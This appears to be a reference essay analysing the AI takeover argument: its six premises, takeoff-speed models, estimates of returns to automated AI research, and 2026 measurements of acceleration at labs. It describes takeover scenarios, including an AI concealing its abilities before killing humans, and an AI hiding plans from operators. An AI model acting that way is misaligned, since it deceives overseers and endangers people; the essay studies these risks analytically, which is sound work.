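# First-mover advantage and the risk of rapid AI takeover: which premises the argument needs and which it can drop

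## The takeover argument and its six premises

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world against humanity's wishes. According to the best-known argument that this could happen, the first machine of roughly human ability would improve itself, or build better successors, so quickly that no other project could catch up, and it would soon be too powerful for anyone to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and researchers have disputed its parts since.

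The argument is about first-mover advantage, which is any benefit of reaching a capability before others do. Most such advantages are small or brief. For example, a firm that launches a product first may have a few good quarters before its competitors copy it. Bostrom thought that with AI the advantage might be total and permanent.

### From Good to Bostrom

The underlying idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His passage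 gives no timetable and doesn't mention rival machines.

Bostrom supplied both. The fourth chapter of his book deals with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, one of the chapter summaries that the AI researcher Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group in 2014, gives his model as a single equation, which in symbols is

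$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is "optimization power" (the effort that goes into making the system smarter) and $R$ is "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to make the system smarter). Human engineers supply nearly all of $O$ at first. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to supply most of it. If $R$ is constant and a team of fixed size does the work, intelligence grows linearly. If $R$ is constant and the system improves itself, so that $O$ grows in proportion to $I$, intelligence grows exponentially. If the system improves itself and $R$ falls as $I$ rises, growth is faster than exponential.

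None of this determines how fast a takeoff would be, since exponential growth can mean doubling every hour or every thirty years. Bostrom's case for a short takeoff rests on judgements about $O$ and $R$. Money and talent would pour in once a machine reached human level, raising $O$. A project might lower $R$ by buying far more hardware, letting the machine read the whole internet, or finding one last insight that makes the other pieces work. He concluded that a takeoff of years or less was likely, though he could not exclude a slower one.

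Grace was not persuaded. She found the step from rapid outside investment to explosive growth or the crossover most open to dispute. To show how far away a crossover can be, she imagined Google making its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If employees spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its time. This creates a real but very weak feedback loop, in which the company's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

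According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom's fifth chapter asks whether one of the competing projects could obtain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for complete world domination, whether or not the holder uses it. How much superiority that takes depends on the era. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be good enough today.

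The length of the takeoff determines how much a head start matters. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. With a six-month lead, the follower would be only slightly behind for most of a ten-year takeoff, but if the takeoff lasted a week, the leader would finish before the follower began. Even when two takeoffs overlap, accelerating growth can leave the follower far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

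A project with such an advantage could form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and it could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enough people accept and enforce.

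An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed over whether it could have. One thought a quick attack on Soviet cities would have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. A third, drawing on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, said that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of supremacy and destruction, but that an AI without such an aversion might accept it. Bostrom thought a superintelligence was more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton.

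### Speed and continuity

"Fast" and "sudden" have different meanings in this debate. A sudden takeoff involves a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend, but a takeoff can be fast without one.

Older examples show every combination of speed and continuity. Firearms were slow and continuous. Early guns were in many ways worse than crossbows, and gunsmiths improved them over centuries. The atomic bomb was fast and discontinuous, since the first test released thousands of times more energy for the weapon's weight than any earlier explosive. Powered flight was discontinuous but slow to develop. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but airlines did not begin regular transatlantic passenger service by aeroplane until 1939. A bacterial culture that doubles every twenty minutes is fast but continuous, growing about four-thousandfold in four hours without departing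 from its trend.

An AI takeoff could be continuous but fast, like the growth of bacteria. AI systems might do a twentieth of the work of AI research, then a fifth, then nearly all of it, with each stage shortening the next until the last stretch takes weeks. Takeoff could also be sudden, like a bomb that does little until its final component is in place. People who expect continuity think that weaker systems will give warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this view in which AI will accelerate its own development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. How useful the warning is depends on how long those stages last.

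Here, "gradual takeoff" means a takeoff that spreads over years and many developers, without sudden jumps. It may still be very quick by historical standards.

### Two measures of speed

Bostrom defined the speed of a takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He chose these ranges because they differ in how much people can do in response. A slow takeoff leaves time to adapt. In a fast one, Bostrom warned, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," and humanity has only the preparations it has already made.

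His bands leave a gap between days and months, and they put a takeoff of three months in the same class as one of three years. The takeover argument depends on whether institutions can respond during the takeoff, and three months is too short to pass most laws, let alone negotiate a treaty. A takeoff lasting months or less therefore counts as fast here.

The other common measure uses economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects gradual progress, proposed it in 2018. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year and the world economy now grows at roughly 3 percent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year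 doubling* examines historical estimates of world output for more abrupt growth, in which output doubled over some period without ever having doubled before over a period four times as long. It identifies two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records for the older case are sparse.

The two measures can disagree in either direction. In a report for the research organisation RAND, drafted largely by language models under human direction, Sarma and colleagues note that capabilities might climb rapidly inside a laboratory before it deploys anything. Takeoff would then be fast in elapsed time, while output figures would show nothing unusual.

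*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes the opposite case, in which AI develops without any jump but is too small a part of the economy to affect total output until late. If, for illustration, AI output multiplied by five every year and the rest of the economy grew by 3 percent, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced about a third as much as the rest of the economy. Total output would have risen by only about half in the four years up to that moment, so Christiano's test would class the takeoff as fast, although AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

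A further difficulty is that economic output may be useless as a warning if the takeover comes early, even though it is a reasonable measure of how much AI has changed the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, remarks that the economic framing would probably work if someone could put a dollar value on whatever AIs build for themselves after wiping out humanity.

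### The six premises

Bostrom did not write his argument as a numbered list. The following division is this reference's own reconstruction.

1. *Speed premise:* AI will go from human level to far beyond it in a very short time.
2. *Lead premise:* One project will be well ahead of all others during that time.
3. *Conversion premise:* Such a lead in AI can be turned into power over everyone else.
4. *Unity premise:* The AI systems that hold the advantage act together as one agent.
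5. *Motive premise:* The holder of the advantage has aims that conflict with humanity's and will act on them.
6. *Correction premise:* Humans will not notice and fix the problem in time.

*Conclusion:* One AI will take control of the world, and humanity will not get it back.

A fast takeoff does no damage by itself, and it can happen without a leader, as it would if a dozen projects all reached superintelligence in the same week. The speed premise matters because it supports two others. Speed turns a modest head start into a large gap in ability, which supports the lead premise, and leaves less time to react, which supports the correction premise. Someone who rejects fast takeoff removes one support for each of these premises, but still has to check whether they have other support.

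The lead premise rules out the most obvious defence, another AI of similar strength. Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, objected that new technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, before a small group can use them to dominate. He argued that anyone who expects a decisive advantage has to explain why AI would be unusual.

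The argument also needs the conversion premise, that an AI cleverer than everyone could turn that advantage into power over them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius of the stone age, with Bob, an average modern American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he has inherited the knowledge and institutions of millions of other people. If human power comes mostly from that inheritance, an AI somewhat smarter than a person gains little until it has access to the inheritance too, and people have some control over that access. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing information and at coordinating, so her point counts more against a quick victory for a mildly superhuman AI than against an eventual one.

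The unity premise is that the running copies of an AI pursue a common plan. It is easy to miss because stories about superintelligence usually feature one machine. Grace noted in 2014 that all the copies together might be more capable than the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive advantage, because different people control different copies. She called this the usual outcome for a technology.

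Bostrom's sixth chapter shows how the correction premise might hold even if people are watching. In its takeover scenario, the AI first conceals its abilities and prepares in secret. It then carries out its plan openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's summary of the chapter, calls this phase overt implementation. People would have to notice the danger while the AI was still hiding it, because by the overt phase it would be too late to stop it.

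The conclusion needs all six premises. If they were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent. But speed makes two of the other premises more likely, so multiplying separate estimates would understate the risk. A low figure would also apply only to this route to catastrophe.

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, divides the subject differently, into six nested questions: whether a superintelligent machine is possible, whether humans will build it, whether the takeoff will be hard or soft, whether a soft takeoff will produce a global hegemon, whether the hegemon will be malevolent or benevolent, and how humans will relate to the machines if there is no hegemon. The premises above assume the answer to the first two is yes. Bess raises the question of a hegemon only for a soft takeoff, as if a hard one settled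 it. But a hard takeoff could have two leaders, or a leader that cannot turn its intelligence into force, and separate premises for speed, lead and conversion allow for both cases.

### Three conclusions that often run together

"AI takes over" can mean that one AI rules the world, that humanity permanently loses control of its future, or that very many people die. Writers shift between these meanings, partly because all three happen at nearly the same time in the classic story.

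One AI could rule without anyone dying or humanity losing control. Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that does little more than guarantee security in the background and that its inhabitants hardly ever detect. He also allows that a singleton's inhabitants, or their elected representatives, might decide its goals, in which case humanity would arguably have kept control.

Humanity could also lose control without any single ruler. Grace describes two routes to disaster in the basic case for existential risk from AI. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, or a set of AI systems might gradually come to control the future because they are better than people at acquiring power and resources. The gradual route does not require one project to be far ahead or the systems to act as a single agent.

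An AI might cause mass death without winning, for example by launching an attack that kills a large part of humanity and destroys the AI as well. *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. The researcher Kaj Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for superiority that is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not enough for domination.

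A premise that one of these conclusions needs can therefore be unnecessary for another. The first conclusion, that one AI rules, needs the unity premise by definition, because the systems holding power must act as one agent. Humanity could lose control without that premise being true, to thousands of AI systems that have no common plan. Likewise, an AI that means to rule has to be out of its rivals' reach, but one that releases an engineered pathogen only has to get past the defences, and its lead over the next project makes little difference to the harm.

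### The premise that no version can drop

Every version of the argument needs the motive premise. Suppose the other five hold: one AI has quickly pulled ahead, its copies act together, it could overpower everyone, and nobody could stop it in time. If its aims match humanity's, the result is a benevolent singleton or an AI that leaves people in charge. If its only aim is to carry out its owners' instructions, the owners hold the power. They may do terrible things with it, but that would be a human coup. An AI system without conflicting aims could still kill people by malfunctioning, but that would be an accident that left no AI in control.

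The premise does not require malice. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but they would conflict if there were too little energy for both projects. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal that needs a lot of resources could conflict with humanity in the same way. Bostrom begins his case for the premise with the orthogonality thesis, the claim in *Superintelligence* that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that a very intelligent system need not share human values. The thesis implies that bad aims are possible but does not establish how probable they are, a question with a large literature of its own.

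The rest of this report assumes the motive premise without further argument, though it is open to serious doubt. Grace argues that useful AI systems may pursue goals only weakly, without seeking out every means to them, and that training may give them values close enough to human ones for the remaining differences to be harmless. Many systems may also care only about the near future, and even for those with longer plans, taking over the world requires so much effort and so many resources that it may hardly ever be the best way to get what they want. Grace was writing in August 2022, when she could picture an economy where most demand was for tools like the image generator DALL-E, and the AI agents now in use weaken that part of her case. Overall, she thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

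## How AI research by AI could make progress fast

Bostrom's case for a short takeoff rested on his judgement of how much effort would go into improving AI and how hard it would be to improve. AI systems now do part of that work, and researchers have begun to collect data on both the effort and the difficulty. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these data to argue that AI research could soon speed itself up dramatically. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, along with other academics, policy researchers and AI company staff.

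### The feedback loop

A developer uses an AI system to do some of its research and runs many copies at once, so its research workforce grows without hiring. The larger workforce builds a better system, which can do more of the research or do it faster, and the workforce grows again.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be from the computing capacity that OpenAI already has for running its models. That capacity can produce about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the daily work of 20 million researchers, and a tenfold error in either direction would make it 2 million or 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as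 good as human experts will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that all the capacity now serving customers is used for research.

Earlier technologies had feedback loops too, such as better computer chips running better chip-design tools. But people did most of the design work, so each improvement sped up only a small part of the process, as in Grace's example of a search engine that saves its own engineers a little time. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the research. If AI did all the research, efficiency gains at their present pace would multiply the research workforce by a hundred within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

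AI can speed up its own development by improving chips or software, and the software route is much quicker. Software here means the data, algorithms, code and procedures that developers use to train and run AI. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can use it on the chips it already owns and put the resulting system to work on research almost at once. A better chip design adds to computing power only after years of manufacturing and construction.

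In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the loop of AI improving AI takes decades when it involves inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, and months when it involves improving a model's main training run. Redesigning a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds, but he thinks a system that redesigned only its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends mostly on changes to the models themselves, made on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

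### When the loop speeds up

A feedback loop can also fade. If each discovery is harder to make than the last, a growing workforce may produce slower and slower progress. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this contest, and researchers now apply it to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the level of software and $L$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 1$, each doubling of $A$ takes a workforce of constant size twice as long as the previous one. In Bostrom's terms, $L^{\lambda}$ is the optimization power and $A^{\beta-1}$ is the recalcitrance.

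While people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Writing $L = kA$ and substituting gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The second equation gives the growth rate of software when research is fully automated. How this rate changes as $A$ rises depends on the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$. The rate rises if $r$ is above 1, falls if $r$ is below 1, and stays constant if $r$ is exactly 1, which makes growth exponential.

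If the growth rate is constant, $A^{-\beta}L^{\lambda}$ is constant too, so software $A$ doubles $r$ times each time labour $L$ doubles. At $r = 1.5$, one doubling of labour produces one and a half doublings of software. After full automation, those are also one and a half doublings of labour, so growth accelerates.

For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the first doubling of software after full automation takes 12 months. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, which is about 1.41 for $r = 1.5$ and about 0.87 for $r = 0.8$.

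| Doubling of software | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 13.8 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 12 | 4.2 |
| All four together | 59.8 | 48 | 30.7 |

The value of $r$ shows whether automated research accelerates, but it leaves out the initial jump in labour from automation. If automation multiplied labour by a thousand overnight, with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and enough computing power for all the experiments, progress would at first be about 32 times as fast. Since $r$ is only 0.5, progress would then slow steadily, but software would improve a thousandfold before the pace fell back to where it started. If software had been doubling every 12 months, that improvement would take a little under three years instead of ten. A value of $r$ below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a very quick takeoff.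 Real automation arrives task by task, however, which spreads the jump over time.

### How large r is

The evidence on $r$ in AI research is thin. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for three subfields from historical data. They measured labour by counting the distinct authors who had published in each subfield. Estimates of this kind measure software by training efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given ability.

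Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would imply. Averaged over the subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through better software alone. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and software would be more than 350 times as efficient as at the start. If the equation still held, all later doublings would happen within another two months. This takeoff has no sudden jump, but most of the change comes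 at the end. The calculation assumes that $r$ stays constant and that nothing else, such as limited computing power for experiments or tasks that are hard to automate, slows the feedback loop.

The average $\lambda$ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually assume a $\lambda$ of at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ stays the same, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17, so the conclusion still holds.

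Other problems with the data could make the true value of $r$ higher or lower than estimated. The estimates come from years in which developers were also using far more computing power, and some of the gains credited to software may have depended on that. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, $r$ would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical figures suggest. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would raise $r$. Gains in the quality of researchers would raise it too, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Counting authors could bias the result either way, because people in neighbouring fields also contribute.

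The equation itself is also uncertain. Economists have tested models like this on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. $r$ must eventually fall below 1, as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### Growth with and without an asymptote

At $r = 1.5$, the doubling times in the example are 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on, and their sum never exceeds about 41 months. Under the equation, software therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called a vertical asymptote or singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach that point. He is interested in what it would take for one to grow this way even for a while.

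His answer depends on AI development happening in steps. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to train a better system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it never falls below a month, at most twelve generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total at the end of the year is finite, however large the gains were.

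An asymptote needs infinitely many generations before a fixed date, so the generation time has to fall towards zero, and quickly. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all of them fit into two years. In symbols, with $T_n$ for the duration of generation $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ for the improvement it brings, growth has a vertical asymptote exactly when

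$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

Improvements of constant size satisfy the condition on $\Delta A_n$. What matters is the time they take.

Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of doubling chip speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. To keep to this schedule, they would soon have to design and manufacture a new generation of chips in a week, then in an hour. Training a model also takes time, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

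Without an asymptote, growth can still be faster than any exponential. One equation that produces such growth is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

Here the growth rate is $\log A$, which rises without limit as $A$ rises, but $A$ is finite at every date. This equation might describe a population of AI researchers in which each one contributes slightly more as the total grows, because each learns from the others. Among continuous equations, growth that keeps accelerating in this way but stays finite is a narrow special case. When improvement comes in steps of fixed duration, it occurs whenever the gain per step grows more than proportionally with $A$. For example, if each generation adds the square of the current level, a level of 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If a generation takes three months, this growth takes fifteen months, and the level remains finite at every later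 date.

The speed premise does not need a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade's progress, even though the shape of the curve would not change. The trajectory he finds plausible starts with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as automation shortens the generation time, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once the generation time can fall no further, and finally levels off.

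Ord's analysis also implies that an estimate of $r$ based on a few years of returns can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote in growth, because that depends on the whole course of the process. Even if the growth rate rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent a month, there may be no asymptote. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

### Measurements inside laboratories

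AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. This figure overstates AI's share of the research, since writing code is only part of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

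In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Leading here means completing the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any bias in how they judge Claude's contribution affects the result.

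Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data. In that extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The data series is short, and the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over to AI than the first ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that an AI system that designs and develops its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

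None of these figures shows that AI is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 investigating whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They measured progress mainly by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

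Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, and that including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

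The number also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) notes that other methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

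Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

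A company's own summary can be even harder to interpret. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of that report to calculate a speedup by a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The acceleration is more certain than AI's share of it. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that companies also use compute for experiments, and that they have a strong incentive to give researchers more of it when AI makes those researchers more productive. He calculates that counting the growth in experimental compute brings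 AI's share below half.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both labour and computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. If the two inputs matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to a tenfold increase in labour.

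Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to agree. But METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic employees provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the framing was a problem, and previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Cotra's calculation assumes a square root, which makes the increase in labour look very large but also makes it harder for the feedback loop to keep accelerating. A square root means $\lambda = 0.5$, far below the average of 1.40 from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. With a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, $r$ would then exceed 1 only if $\beta$ were below 0.5.

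Even if we knew that AI had doubled the pace of research, we would not know whether $r$ is above 1. While AI is taking over more of the work, labour grows, so progress can speed up at any value of $r$. We can tell whether $r$ is above 1 only when there is little human work left to replace, and Anthropic has not reached that point. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life."

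Those parts of the work require judgement about which experiments are worth running. Chan and colleagues cite some early successes by AI systems. In some situations, these systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. On one AI safety research problem, they found better solutions than human experts did. An automated pipeline also generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

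Models do worse on work that is hard to score. In November 2026 METR published capability tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made their largest recent gains by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a new research direction, because it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was right.

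## Objections to a fast takeoff and the replies

Some critics of a fast takeoff deny that AI itself could improve so quickly. They argue that technologies rarely leap ahead of their trends, that intelligence consists of many small pieces of knowledge, that ideas get harder to find, that experiments need scarce computing power, or that a few slow tasks will hold up all the others. Other critics accept rapid progress in the laboratory but expect its effects to arrive slowly, because physical experiments take time and people need years to adopt a new technology.

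Only doubts about AI progress itself count directly against the speed premise. The premise would be true if a laboratory built a far superhuman system in six months, even if hospitals and factories took twenty years to use it. Such delays in AI's effects are relevant to the conversion premise instead.

### Large jumps are rare

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly less powerful system first. He thinks this weaker system would already transform the world, with nearly as much effect on economic growth and military strength as the more powerful one. When the most powerful system appeared, it would then have near-equals from the start, and people would already have seen what AI can do.

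This argument is against a leap, but Christiano does not deny rapid growth. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as finding an intelligence explosion very likely, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The history of technology gives his view some support. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015–2020), Grace and three co-authors examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They measured the size of jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year jump.

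Twenty of the 38 trends contained a sudden jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred years' worth. In many cases, the earlier data were too irregular to show what progress to expect. Twelve trends contained clear jumps of more than a century's worth, all caused by ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb. Twelve out of 38 overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain them.

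Jumps were also concentrated in measures of a single feature. Of 16 trends in a product feature, such as the size of ships, 11 had a jump of more than a century, compared with none of the six trends in how well a product did its job. Ratings of the best chess programs show no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition also shows no such jump in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, won its competition, although only two earlier years of results exist for comparison.

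Those who expect a jump can reply that several of the ten events involved thresholds, as *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) explains. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because they couldn't fly far enough. When one managed the distance in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped at once after sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes. AI research might have a similar threshold. If systems get better at parts of a research project but still need a person to complete it, their speed makes little difference until they can do a whole project alone.

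Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long expected a sudden takeoff, adds that an AI's strategy could change suddenly at a threshold. An AI that can hide most of its plans from its operators still has reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it misbehaving. If it became slightly better at hiding its plans, it could lose that reason and behave completely differently.

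A more basic problem with the survey is that the size of a jump depends on the past trend it is measured against. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came around 400 years early if we assume steady exponential growth in the size of British warships. But the growth of warships had been accelerating, and against that trend the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. An intelligence explosion that followed an accelerating trend could likewise transform the world in a few months without counting as a jump.

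Christiano's objection has held up well as an argument against sudden leaps. Up to late 2026, AI companies have released a series of slightly better systems. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, which is far short of a century of progress in a year. The objection is much weaker against a takeoff that is fast and continuous. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this is less likely than with one.

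### One insight or many

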